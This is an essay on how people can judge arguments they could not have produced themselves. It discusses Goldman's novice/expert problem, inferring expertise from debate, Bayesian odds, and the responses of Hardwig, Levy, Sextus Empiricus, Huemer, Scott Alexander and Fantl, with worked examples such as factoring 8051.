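# Judging arguments one could not have produced oneself

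## Finding, checking and understanding an argument

An argument is a set of statements, the premises, that someone offers in support of another statement, the conclusion. People often meet arguments they could not have produced themselves. A patient listens to a cardiologist explain why she needs an operation, a juror listens to a statistician, and many people now get such arguments from AI systems. The listener has to decide how much to believe, but may have no way of noticing when a bad argument is convincing or a good one is unconvincing.

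Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses a closely related difficulty that he calls the novice/expert problem, which is how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. A novice cannot settle a question in a domain from their own knowledge and has to rely on others' arguments or word. Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability keeps the novice from becoming an expert before having to decide. A superior reasoner is a person or AI system that can produce arguments in a domain that the listener could not have produced. One can face a superior reasoner without being a novice. A working mathematician who reads a better one still has her own opinions about the subject and can check the other's claims against them. Goldman treats that as a separate problem, because the novice has no such opinions or does not trust them enough to use them.

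### Four things to do with an argument

A listener might produce an argument, check its steps, understand it, or simply find it persuasive. A small arithmetic problem shows how much these differ. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest from around 1960 in which he had five minutes to write 8051 as a product of smaller whole numbers. He was good at arithmetic and could have tried every divisor up to about 90, the square root of 8051, in that time. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and began dividing too late to solve the problem. The trick was to see that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

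Few people could factor 8051 into 83 × 97 in their heads, but almost anyone can confirm the answer, since 83 × 100 is 8300, three 83s are 249, and 8300 − 249 is 8051. Once the listener has multiplied, it doesn't matter whether the person who supplied the factors was a genius or a liar, or used a sound method or a lucky guess. If someone else proposes 87 × 93, that looks just as plausible, because both numbers are near 90 and the last digit is right, but multiplying them gives 8091.

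The gap between finding and checking widens with bigger numbers. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland quote the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, who in the 1870s asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The numbers are 89,681 and 96,079. Finding them by hand could take weeks, but multiplying them to check takes a few minutes.

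Multiplying is an example of step-checking, which means testing whether each step of an argument follows from the ones before it. Someone who has multiplied 83 by 97 knows that the claim is true but not how anyone found it. Understanding the whole goes further and means grasping why an argument works, so that one can summarise it, adapt it and say what each part is for. A person who has understood the trick with the squares can use it again on 9991, which is 100² − 3² and so 97 × 103. That person can also say when the trick will be slow. As Pomerance explains, it works quickly only when a number has a divisor near its square root, and only a small fraction of numbers do. Persuasiveness is how strongly an argument moves a listener, whether or not it is correct, and the factors 87 and 93 were persuasive to some extent.

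Some claims take more work to check. The claim that 8053 is prime, meaning that it has no factors except itself and 1, is also true, but there is no pair of numbers to multiply to check it. The simplest check is to divide 8053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89, which is about as much work as Pomerance faced in his contest. The ease of checking therefore depends on the form of the claim and on what evidence the speaker provides with it. Computer scientists have a theory of how a weak checker can test a stronger prover when there is no convenient pair of factors to multiply.

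### Premises out of reach

Factoring also differs from most subjects in that everything the listener needs is on the page. This is not true of a claim about a drug. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig imagines that a cancer researcher tells him, without showing him the studies, that laetrile, a substance once promoted as a cancer cure, does not work. The researcher's full argument might run as follows. If laetrile cured cancer, patients who took it in well-run trials would have done better than other patients. They did not do better. Therefore laetrile does not cure cancer.

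According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. A listener with no medical knowledge can see that the laetrile argument is valid. Whether it is sound depends on the second premise, which is about what happened to patients the listener never met, in trials whose design the listener may be unable to judge. Reading the papers might not help much. Hardwig says he could probably understand studies of how mass media affect voters, but is not competent to assess their merits because he does not know the methods of social science.

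The example also shows the difference between accepting an argument and taking someone's word. To accept an argument is to believe its conclusion because one believes the premises and sees that they support it. To take someone's word is to believe a statement because the speaker made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes taking someone's word as uncomfortable because the hearer does not check the report and the speaker may lie, be wrong or put things badly. In the laetrile case the listener does both, making the inference independently but taking the crucial premise on trust. A conclusion reached this way is no safer than the trust behind its weakest premise, even if the logic is valid, and a listener who has enjoyed following the logic may forget how much was taken on trust.

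Some philosophers hold that trust needs no special defence. Goldman quotes Tyler Burge, who says a person may accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Goldman replies that what the hearer knows about the speaker still makes a great difference. If a stranger utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition, the hearer has good reason to believe it if he turns out to be a mathematics professor, but much less if he turns out to be nine years old. Burge's principle also doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because it entitles the hearer to start by trusting both, and nobody can end up believing both.

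### Evidence and odds

Many arguments do not even aim at validity. Stanford's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, a teaching page, calls an argument inductive when its premises claim to provide only some grounds for the conclusion. The listener then needs to know how much support they give. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how a new piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. In its simplest form it deals in odds:

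odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule above follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a claim given the evidence is P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence), where the bar means "given". Dividing this by the same expression for the claim being false cancels P(evidence) and gives the rule.

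Suppose a listener gives a new drug a one in five chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a trial comes out in its favour. If such trials favour 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that do not, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. The odds rise to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%, so the drug is still more likely to fail than to work. A listener who considered only how well the result fitted the hypothesis that the drug works would miss this, because the answer depends just as much on the 30%.

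The same calculation applies when the evidence is that a certain speaker has produced an argument in which the listener finds no mistake. If speakers of that kind can do this three times as often for true conclusions as for false ones, the ratio is again 3. If they can do it equally often for both, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however impressive the argument. A novice can usually form some idea of how good a case there would be for a true claim, but will find it much harder to estimate how good a case a clever speaker could make for a false one.

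### The doctor and the orator

Plato raises this problem in the *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), where Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance might be a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates questions what good this would do by asking whether a man who had it but knew no medicine could tell a real doctor from a pretender (170d–e). He would have to find out whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether what he does is right, and nobody can judge either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can recognise a doctor, just as craftsmen can usually judge only others of their own craft.

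The argument is more or less valid, but its weak premise is that judging a doctor's words takes the same art as producing them. The corresponding premise is false for factors of 8051, which one can check by multiplying. It is much more plausible for a diagnosis, which can't be checked that way. The passage therefore doesn't establish that laypeople can never judge experts, but it does show that they would need a test that requires less knowledge than the expert has.

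The layman in Plato's *Charmides* cannot tell who has knowledge, and the *Gorgias* adds someone who profits from this. In Lamb's 1925 translation of the *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when the doctor could not (456). He adds that if an orator and a doctor had to compete in speech before the Assembly for the post of physician, the orator would win it if he wanted it. When Socrates asks whom the orator convinces, Gorgias grants that he means the crowd, that the crowd means the ignorant, and that he would be no more convincing than the doctor before people who know (459, on Perseus). It follows that an ignorant audience will find a speaker without knowledge more convincing than one who has it.

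Gorgias's two stories show rhetoric doing both good and harm, which makes the passage more useful than a plain attack on rhetoric. At the bedside, the doctor presumably has the better reasons but fails to persuade the patient, and the orator's skill gets the patient to do the sensible thing. In the Assembly, the same skill puts the wrong man in charge of the sick. The orator is equally persuasive in both cases, so a listener who notices only that he has been moved can't tell which case he is in. The stories are a boast by a character in a dialogue, and it would take experiments to find out how often real audiences prefer the orator.

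### Is reliance on experts blind?

Hardwig presents a stark form of the modern problem, in which a layperson B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a proposition p. B has not done the inquiry, could perhaps never learn to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational. Otherwise, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational, and that share would grow as a society learned more.

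Deference leaves B with few ways to check A, however. B might spot a few quacks by asking the right questions, but only the more obvious ones. B can ask other experts about A, but this only lengthens the chain of reliance. If B thinks of an objection, only someone with A's expertise can judge whether it is any good, and B may have to accept that it is not "even though it still seems good to him". Hardwig allows B to refuse to defer on grounds such as A's bias or bad faith. He concedes that when the best experts disagree, B has no rational way to choose between them and must either suspend belief or believe on an admittedly nonrational basis. Goldman reports that Hardwig, in a 1991 paper, called such trust "at least partially blind" and then called the resulting knowledge blind without that qualification.

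Experts are in the same position outside their own specialty, and sometimes inside it. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Rolin's *Trust in Science* draws on Hardwig's 1991 paper to make the general point that gathering and analysing the evidence often takes more time or money than any one scientist has. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whose book Nguyen discusses in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that each specialised field now has its own jargon and form of reasoning, which people in other fields cannot follow.

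Hardwig argues that B's reasons are not evidence for p at all, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than it was before. This step looks doubtful, and under Bayes' rule it cannot be right for B. If experts like A assert things more often when they are true than when they are false, then A's assertion has a likelihood ratio above 1 and should raise B's odds on p. Hardwig anticipates this kind of objection and replies that B's reasons depend on A's in any case, which seems correct. When B hears of A's evidence about laetrile, B's own evidence grows but the total evidence about laetrile does not. The likelihood ratio B uses, however, comes from facts about A, such as training, record and honesty, not from anything B can see in the argument.

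Goldman objects to the word "blind" because it seems to imply that a layperson can never be rationally justified in trusting an expert. The example of the professor and the nine-year-old already shows that this is too strong. It does not show that the hearer can judge the mathematics, so it does not refute Hardwig's claim on that narrower point. Arithmetic of the kind Pomerance describes does limit the claim, because a listener who could not have found the answer can check it instead of trusting the person who did. Neither philosopher settles how much of human argument is like 8051 and how much is like laetrile.

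### Where evidence might come from

Philosophers can work out what would count as a good reason for a novice. Goldman suggests that dialectical superiority, which means rebutting an opponent's points while one's own go unanswered, is some sign of expertise, but we cannot find out by reflection whether real listeners read that sign correctly. Mathematical models describe what a perfectly rational listener should conclude when an advocate withholds evidence or chooses the test, and they apply to real people only as far as their assumptions do.

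Mathematics has had proofs that almost nobody could check, and these cases show how a community of experts responds, though without a control group. Proof assistants, a newer development, are programs that accept a proof written as code only if every step follows from the stated axioms. Researchers also use them to check AI-generated proofs, including several from 2026. The software can check the steps, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement in the code is the one people meant to prove.

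Unlike the other methods, experiments can measure sensitivity, which is whether people trust good arguments more than bad ones rather than simply trusting all arguments more or less. The experimenter has to know which arguments are good, which is easy with short proofs and harder with explanations of how the world works. In court, where the stakes are real, researchers seldom know which expert was right. Experiments with AI debaters and advisers come closest to a novice facing a superior reasoner, but they also require known answers, so most of them use questions that some human could already answer.

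## Goldman's proposal to infer expertise from performance in debate

A novice who cannot tell whether an expert's claims are true may still be able to tell how well the expert defends them. Goldman explores this possibility in the third section of his paper. His novice faces two putative experts (people who claim expertise but may not have it) who contradict each other. Often the novice hears only their conclusions or a newspaper's short account of their reasons, but the proposal requires the novice to hear the arguments themselves, ideally in a full debate where each expert defends her own view and attacks the other's.

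### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Suppose a patient hears one cardiologist, Adams, recommend an operation and another, Baker, recommend a drug. If Adams says that Baker owns shares in the company that makes the drug, the patient may be able to look this up. She has no comparable way to find out whether the drug would work as well for her as the operation.

In Goldman's terms, the remark about the shares is exoteric, because it lies outside the field of expertise and the novice may be able to learn whether it is true. An esoteric statement belongs to the field, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Goldman adds in a footnote that a statement can be esoteric in two ways. "Your fractional flow reserve is 0.78" is semantically esoteric to the patient, because she does not know what the words mean. "Patients like you live longer with the operation" is epistemically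 esoteric, because she understands every word and still can't assess the claim, so a doctor can't remove this obstacle by explaining the vocabulary.

Later in the paper, Goldman points out that a statement is esoteric only relative to someone's position. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but on that day anyone on the street in Santa Fe will know. Medical predictions can become exoteric too. If Adams predicts that the patient's chest pain will be gone a month after the operation, the patient will find out whether he was right, though too late to help her choose.

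### Two ways to be justified by an argument

Direct argumentative justification means believing a conclusion because one is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they support it. Someone who has multiplied 83 by 97 has this kind of justification for their answer.

Goldman thinks that when experts disagree, a novice will have a hard time becoming justified in believing a conclusion by assessing the arguments for it. Suppose a patient hears two doctors, Adams and Baker, argue for opposing conclusions. She doesn't know some of their premises. She also can't easily judge how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion, and the doctors will usually disagree about that too. Nor does she know most of the objections specialists would raise, how those objections might be answered, or what evidence either doctor has left out.

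Indirect argumentative justification means believing a conclusion because the way a speaker argued is evidence that the speaker has greater expertise. It relies on facts about the speaker, much as a juror does when judging between two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can learn whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is.

Suppose the two cardiologists debate as the experts do in Goldman's example. Adams presents an apparent rebuttal whenever Baker offers evidence for the drug, but Baker never manages one when Adams offers evidence for the operation. The patient can't judge whether the rebuttals are correct, or how strongly Adams's unanswered evidence supports the operation, but she can see the pattern. Goldman calls it dialectical superiority, and stresses that he means more than greater debating skill.

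The patient infers from this pattern that Adams has more expertise on the question, meaning more information or a better method of using it. In this inference to the best explanation, the patient accepts the hypothesis that would best explain what she has observed. She then infers from Adams's greater expertise that Adams's conclusion is more likely to be true. She still has none of Adams's own reasons for recommending the operation, but she has a reason to think that they are better than Baker's. Goldman complains that Hardwig gives this possibility too little attention.

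Goldman describes dialectical superiority as a non-conclusive indicator of expertise, and he puts much less weight on quickness and smoothness. A fast reply may mean that the speaker has met the objection before and thought it through. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are, which makes the proper use of indirect argumentative justification "a very delicate matter". His other four sources of evidence are agreement from additional experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best source.

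### The inference in numbers

Goldman uses likelihood ratios to discuss agreement among experts, though he gives no figures for debates. He shows that if one expert is just as likely to echo another's belief when it is false as when it is true, the echo adds no evidence. By the same test, winning a debate is no evidence of expertise if a non-expert would have been just as likely to win.

Suppose the patient thinks before the debate that Adams and Baker are equally likely to be the better expert, so her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also the better expert shows dialectical superiority in 70% of debates and the worse expert in the other 30%. If Adams shows it, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30, and the odds that Adams is the better expert become 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70.

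Sometimes the truth is harder to explain than the error. If the better expert therefore wins only 40% of debates and the worse wins 60%, the odds that Adams is the better expert fall to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.40, and the patient should trust Adams less for having won. But she would have to know that she was watching such a debate. If she assumed the earlier percentages, she would raise her probability from 0.50 to 0.70 when she should have lowered it to 0.40.

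Training in debate changes the numbers differently, because two trained debaters will each usually seem to have an answer to everything. Suppose the better expert gives this impression in 90% of debates and the worse in 80%. Both can give it in the same debate, so it is weaker evidence of expertise than dialectical superiority. If the patient notices only that Adams had an answer to everything, the ratio is 0.90/0.80 and the probability that Adams is the better expert rises to just 0.53. If she notices that Baker did too, the probability returns to 0.50.

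Goldman's example is more favourable, because Baker visibly fails. If the two performances are independent, the ratio is (0.90 × 0.20)/(0.80 × 0.10), or 2.25, and the probability is 0.69, almost as high as in the first case. But with these figures exactly one speaker fails in only 26% of debates, and in the rest the patient learns nothing about who knows more.

The second inference weakens the result further. If the better expert is right in 80% of their disagreements and the worse in the other 20%, a 0.70 chance that Adams is the better expert gives her conclusion a probability of 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.62. This assumes that the debate is evidence about the conclusion only through what it reveals about expertise. All of these percentages are invented for illustration, and estimating real ones would take experiments.

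### Performance for sale

The legal scholar Scott Brewer had already discussed many of these issues in 1998, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Each group has heard the other's reasons and remains unconvinced. Someone then suggests that a dozen people who are not mathematicians should hear both groups and decide. Brewer argues that American courts do something disturbingly close to this, because judges and jurors who can't assess the science fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanour. He considers the resulting choices "epistemically arbitrary", and thinks that only a person who understood the aims and methods of science could avoid making them.

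According to a footnote in Goldman, Brewer holds that demeanour, or how a witness comes across, is an especially untrustworthy guide to expertise where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in ancient Greece when the sophists taught rhetoric for money, and as there is in adversarial legal systems now. A calm, authoritative manner may once have been more common among people who knew their subject. But once lawyers will pay for it, witnesses on both sides acquire it, and its likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

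The best reply is that demeanour is different from dialectical superiority. If the patient read a transcript of the debate, he would miss Adams's voice and bearing but could still see which points Baker never answered. This is a good answer to an objection about demeanour alone, but it helps less against the general worry about markets, because anyone who can afford a charming witness can also afford a team to prepare the witness's rebuttals. If only one side has the money, its success in the debate may show little more than that it was better funded.

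"Arbitrary" is still too strong if Brewer means that such performances carry no information. A probability of 0.53 is better than a coin toss, though few people would want a verdict to depend on it. Finding out whether real judges and jurors do better would require studies of trials.

### Real and apparent rebuttals

In Goldman's example, the winner presents an "ostensible" rebuttal each time, and the novice doesn't know whether any of them is correct. Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* turns this into a dilemma. If dialectical competence means raising objections and answering questions quickly, laypeople can observe it, but a quack may do it as well as an expert or better. If it means raising good objections and giving correct answers, it is a reliable sign of expertise, but laypeople probably couldn't recognise it without already being experts.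 Grundmann concludes that the criterion has no substantial weight.

Anna-Maria Asunta Eder and Peter Brössel, in a reference entry also called *Experts*, reach a similar verdict about laypeople, for whom they consider argumentative competence of "minimal use" as an indicator of expertise. But they think that when one expert judges another, it is perhaps the strongest indicator apart from track record. If they are right, a listener with some knowledge of the field is much better off than Goldman's novice, even if the speaker knows far more than either.

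A defender of Goldman can reply that Grundmann's dilemma overlooks signs that are useful without being reliable by themselves. A sign is useful if it is more common among better experts than among worse ones. A quack's opponent can also help the novice. If Adams answers Baker with nonsense and Baker knows the subject, Baker can explain what is wrong with the answer, and it then counts against Adams if she has nothing further to offer. A quack can respond with more nonsense, so this helps only if some exchanges end in a failure that the novice can see.

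The patient can notice some failures without knowing any cardiology, such as Baker contradicting himself, answering a different question or misquoting what Adams said five minutes earlier. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Grundmann for a similar reason. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo 2023), she thinks that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can discover that people who deny human-caused climate change evade peer review and show "dialogic irrationality", for instance by repeating claims without answering published refutations. These signs are more likely to expose a careless debater than a careful one.

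Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo object that Goldman treats novices as competent and unbiased. They draw on a review of research by Hugo Mercier, who says that people assess a message partly by how well it fits their existing beliefs and by the arguments for it. People also consider the source's access to information, past performance and diligence, and what the majority thinks. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo see close parallels with Goldman's five sources. The parallel is loose for arguments, because judging an argument's content is closer to direct justification, and Mercier's mechanisms do not include counting whose points went unanswered. Checking messages against one's beliefs may also distort that count. For example, a patient who dreads surgery will probably find Baker's replies adequate and Adams's evasive. Goldman can rightly answer that he was asking what a careful novice may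 infer, but such a novice would have to correct for her own leanings as well as for the speakers' skill.

### Cheap claims and costly refutations

A false claim can take one sentence to make and pages to refute. Saying that 8053 isn't prime takes a moment, but showing that it is prime takes 24 divisions. This imbalance can decide a debate with a time limit. Suppose each speaker has ten minutes, and a false claim takes 15 seconds to make and two minutes to refute. Baker can make 40 false claims. If Adams spends all her time on them, she will refute five, and the novice will see that 35 of Baker's points went unanswered. She will also have no time to present her own case. The more carefully she answers, the worse she will look, and the likelihood ratio can easily fall below 1.

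Goldman's definition provides part of a reply. In his example the speakers offer evidence, and a bare assertion is not evidence, so leaving it unanswered should not count against anyone. Adams can ask Baker to name a factor of 8053, and everybody will see if he fails. The organisers can also allow written answers of any length, or make the speakers settle one point before moving to the next. These remedies are good when available, but they work less well when Baker cites real studies and misdescribes them, because his citations look like evidence and still take much longer to correct than to make. A novice who wants to draw Goldman's inference therefore needs to know something about the rules of the debate as well as who seemed to win.

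### What kind of expert wins debates?

Other critics' objections to Goldman's definition of an expert also affect his second inference. He first defines experts as people who have more true beliefs about their field, fewer false ones, or both, than most people do. As Grundmann reports, the philosophers Oliver Scholz and David Coady point out that a negligent or very sceptical person may have hardly any beliefs about a subject, and so hardly any false ones, without being an expert on it. Similarly, a debater who attacks everything and asserts nothing gives the opponent nothing to rebut. Goldman has an answer in both cases, since he also requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs and to be able to answer new questions, and the winner in his example has put forward evidence of her own.

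Coady disputes that experts have to meet any absolute standard. Without one, the inference from a person's expertise to the truth of their conclusions looks much weaker. Two phrenologists, who judged character by the shape of the skull, could have held a debate in which one rebutted every point the other made, and the winner's conclusions about character would still have been worthless. The inference can fail even with genuine experts. On a question with ten possible answers, the better expert may be right 30% of the time and the worse 10%, so even if the better expert wins the debate, their answer is probably false. Dialectical superiority can thus be a reason to give one expert more credence than the other, which is one of the things Goldman asks about, but it doesn't show that the winner's conclusion is "probably the correct one", as his imagined hearer infers.

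Goldman also recognises a weak sense of "expert" that covers people who know all the evidence and opinions in a field but may be largely wrong about its main questions. Debates seem well suited to revealing this kind of knowledge, because a well-read person with a mistaken theory will have heard every standard objection to it and have a reply ready.

Scholz also objects that accounts of expertise in terms of true belief neglect understanding. According to Eder and Brössel, he has argued that philosophers should look for "symptoms of expertise" instead of a definition. This suits Goldman's proposal quite well, since debating performance is a plausible symptom of understanding. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who immediately tells him the answer to any question. Max can acquire any number of true beliefs this way, but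 he couldn't defend one against an opponent without his friend's help.

But an expert can also do badly in debate. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs of them. Debates favour people who can state their reasons, so a novice who counted unanswered objections might well have ranked him below a fluent lecturer who was wrong more often. Grundmann takes Ramanujan to have been an expert who lacked understanding, while Eder and Brössel think his insights may have been a prime example of understanding, but debates would have put him at a disadvantage on either view.

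### Does using the sign take expertise?

The most sweeping criticism is in Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024). Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are appropriate and that people do use them. But he denies that they can solve the problem for a novice who is really at a loss about whom to trust, because using them well would take the expertise that the novice lacks.

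Levy argues that dialectical superiority only separates people who know little about an issue, or argue badly, from people who are more skilled and smoother. In disputes about climate change, both sides have sophisticated debaters, including some who work for industry, and both appear to have good replies. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time" unless the experts are skilled debaters too. That would be more extreme than the case where the better expert wins only 40% of debates. He cites no measurements to support this claim, and "every single time" is surely an exaggeration.

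Levy's wider argument draws on the idea of epistemic trespassing, in which a genuine expert settles a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence himself. Such judgements are usually less reliable than those of experts in the field, even though the trespasser is intelligent and well trained. Levy thinks a novice who decides which of two experts has the better case is doing much the same thing with even less preparation. Anyone who learns that a judgement was reached this way has a reason to distrust it.

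Levy also remarks that when track records are easy to understand, there tends to be no dispute left for novices to settle, since if the criterion were useful "we'd already have used it by now". The same applies to debates, since a dispute tends to end when one side plainly has no answers. Novices most need help with the disputes that last, in which both sides have learned to answer.

Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities and scientific academies comes to trust the speakers those institutions endorse, and someone who trusts a climate-sceptic network comes to trust its speakers. Both may check credentials and funding conscientiously, but neither can tell from the criteria whether their initial trust was well placed.

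Levy himself supplies some material for a reply. He concedes in a footnote that choosing between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than answering the question from scratch, because one can build on what the rivals agree about. If Adams and Baker agree that the operation is worthwhile only when a certain artery is badly blocked, the patient can ignore most of their quarrel and ask for a scan. She also has two specialists looking for mistakes in each other's case, which someone trespassing alone does not. Levy also allows that extending one's trust adds some value, although less than Goldman hoped.

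The disagreement is then about how the patient could know that the likelihood ratio is above 1. If she believes it only because people she trusts have told her so, Levy is right that the debate has merely extended her trust. Another way to learn it combines two of Goldman's ideas. Some disputed statements later become exoteric, as when the eclipse arrives or the repaired car starts. Someone who had watched many debates about such things and noted how often the winner turned out to be right would have her own evidence of how well winning a debate indicates being right. But few people keep such records, and a ratio learned from debates about car repairs might not hold for debates about heart surgery.

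## Whether an outmatched listener should be moved by an argument at all

A listener who can't judge an argument could take Goldman's indirect route and judge the speaker by how well they argue. The listener could also find no mistake in the argument and still not believe its conclusion. Several philosophers defend this response when the speaker is a much better reasoner. A clever speaker can hide a mistake from a weaker listener, so the listener's failure to find one is only weak evidence that there is none.

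### Refutations nobody has found yet

Sextus Empiricus, a Pyrrhonian sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, held this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), a Pyrrhonian had the skill of finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument. In the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (I.33–34), Sextus considers what to do when someone presents an argument that the sceptic cannot refute. The sceptic can reply that the argument of the speaker's school already existed before the school's founder was born, though nobody had noticed it. An opposing argument may likewise exist undiscovered now, so the sceptic should not assent yet.

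Sextus replies to an argument he can't refute by saying that it may have a refutation no one has discovered yet. An outmatched listener can give this reply without knowing anything about the subject, but that is also its weakness, because it applies equally to every argument, including the multiplication that shows 83 × 97 to be 8051. The undiscovered refutation might also have an undiscovered answer. Sextus can accept both problems because he wants to suspend judgement and has no opinion to defend. But he shows only that a refutation could exist, and a patient who must choose between an operation and a drug needs to know how likely that is.

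### Leaving the argument to the experts

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy. Under Credulity, she adopts the view most experts hold. Under Skepticism, she suspends judgement at once. Under Critical Thinking, she assesses the arguments herself and gives no weight to who endorses them. Huemer assumes that she prefers a true belief to no belief, and no belief to a false one.

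Huemer compares the layperson to someone who must choose between two measuring devices, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. Nobody would choose the less accurate device, even if it were their own eyes. When the experts agree, as they do about evolution, a layperson who thinks the matter through will either reach their conclusion and gain nothing, or fail to reach it, probably because she has made a mistake. When the experts disagree, as Huemer thinks they do about gun control, even well-informed people are evidently unreliable on the question, so she is unlikely to do better and should suspend judgement.

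Huemer also imagines a student who has passed a critical thinking course, studies whether moral statements can be true, and sincerely reports that they can't be. Few professors would adopt this view because the student had reached it. But if they don't think the student's method is reliable enough for them to accept its conclusion, it is hard to see why they advise the student to rely on it.

The comparison with the devices omits the option of using both. Suppose their errors are independent and the two answers start out equally likely. If the devices agree, the odds for their answer are 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If they disagree, the odds for the better device's answer are 4 to 1.5, or 73%. The layperson's own assessment therefore never changes which answer she should favour, but it should affect how confident she is. Huemer considers a compromise of this kind and grants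 that more information would help an ideal reasoner, but he worries that real people give their own impressions too much weight. A layperson who thought she was 90% accurate would overrule the expert whenever they disagreed, and would be wrong in 73% of those cases.

### Convinced by one theory after another

Huemer has to assume how unreliable the layperson is. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 blog post that he reposted in 2019, describes how he learned about his own reliability. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and thought him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

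This ended when Alexander read other writers of the same kind. One theory explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, and others traced it to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. The theories contradicted one another, yet all seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. If someone now shows him a good argument that historians are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

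Being convinced by several incompatible historical theories in turn shows a novice how good a case someone can make for a false claim. A reader who finds each of four such theories convincing can work out, without knowing any history, that at least three of them are false. Anyone can run the same test in another field by reading the best advocates of several rival views before making up their mind about the first.

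Alexander says that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument is and keep his earlier opinion. That is right, but it doesn't justify refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the speaker is correct, as he says he will. A listener who thought there was a 2% chance that historians were wrong should still think so after hearing such an argument. Alexander also has no evidence for his claim that 99% of people, 99% of the time, should not act on whatever conclusions arguments lead them to. He limits his own policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

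### Knowledge that survives an unanswered argument

Fantl (2018), in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, defends the stronger claim that a layperson who can't answer an argument against something they believe may not only keep believing it, but may still know it. Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" if a listener has understood it and spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling, and has at most a vague hunch about what is wrong with it.

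Sometimes a listener can clearly be right to reject an argument without finding its mistake. Let a and b both equal 1. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², and factoring both sides gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, or 2 = 1. Many people can't find the mistake, which is that cancelling a − b means dividing by zero, but they still know that 2 is not 1. Similarly, people know that things move even if they can't answer Zeno's arguments that nothing does.

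Fantl extends this to controversial subjects, where clever people on each side try to devise convincing arguments and often use methods that a layperson can't evaluate. Someone who knows that vaccines don't cause autism should therefore expect that there could easily be a counterargument they couldn't fault. If they know it despite expecting such an argument, meeting one will often make little difference. As Fantl puts it, "unsurprising arguments are often impotent". He quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who asks what best explains a listener's failure to find a flaw. If the best explanation is the listener's own limitations, the listener should not be moved.

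This does not justify ignoring all contrary evidence. A puzzle usually attributed to Saul Kripke supposes that someone knows that Tom stole a book, and so knows that any evidence of Tom's innocence is misleading. It seems to follow that they may disregard such evidence. Gilbert Harman answers that the new evidence can destroy the knowledge. Fantl accepts that surprising evidence can do this, and that someone who only barely knows a thing may lose that knowledge even to an unsurprising argument.

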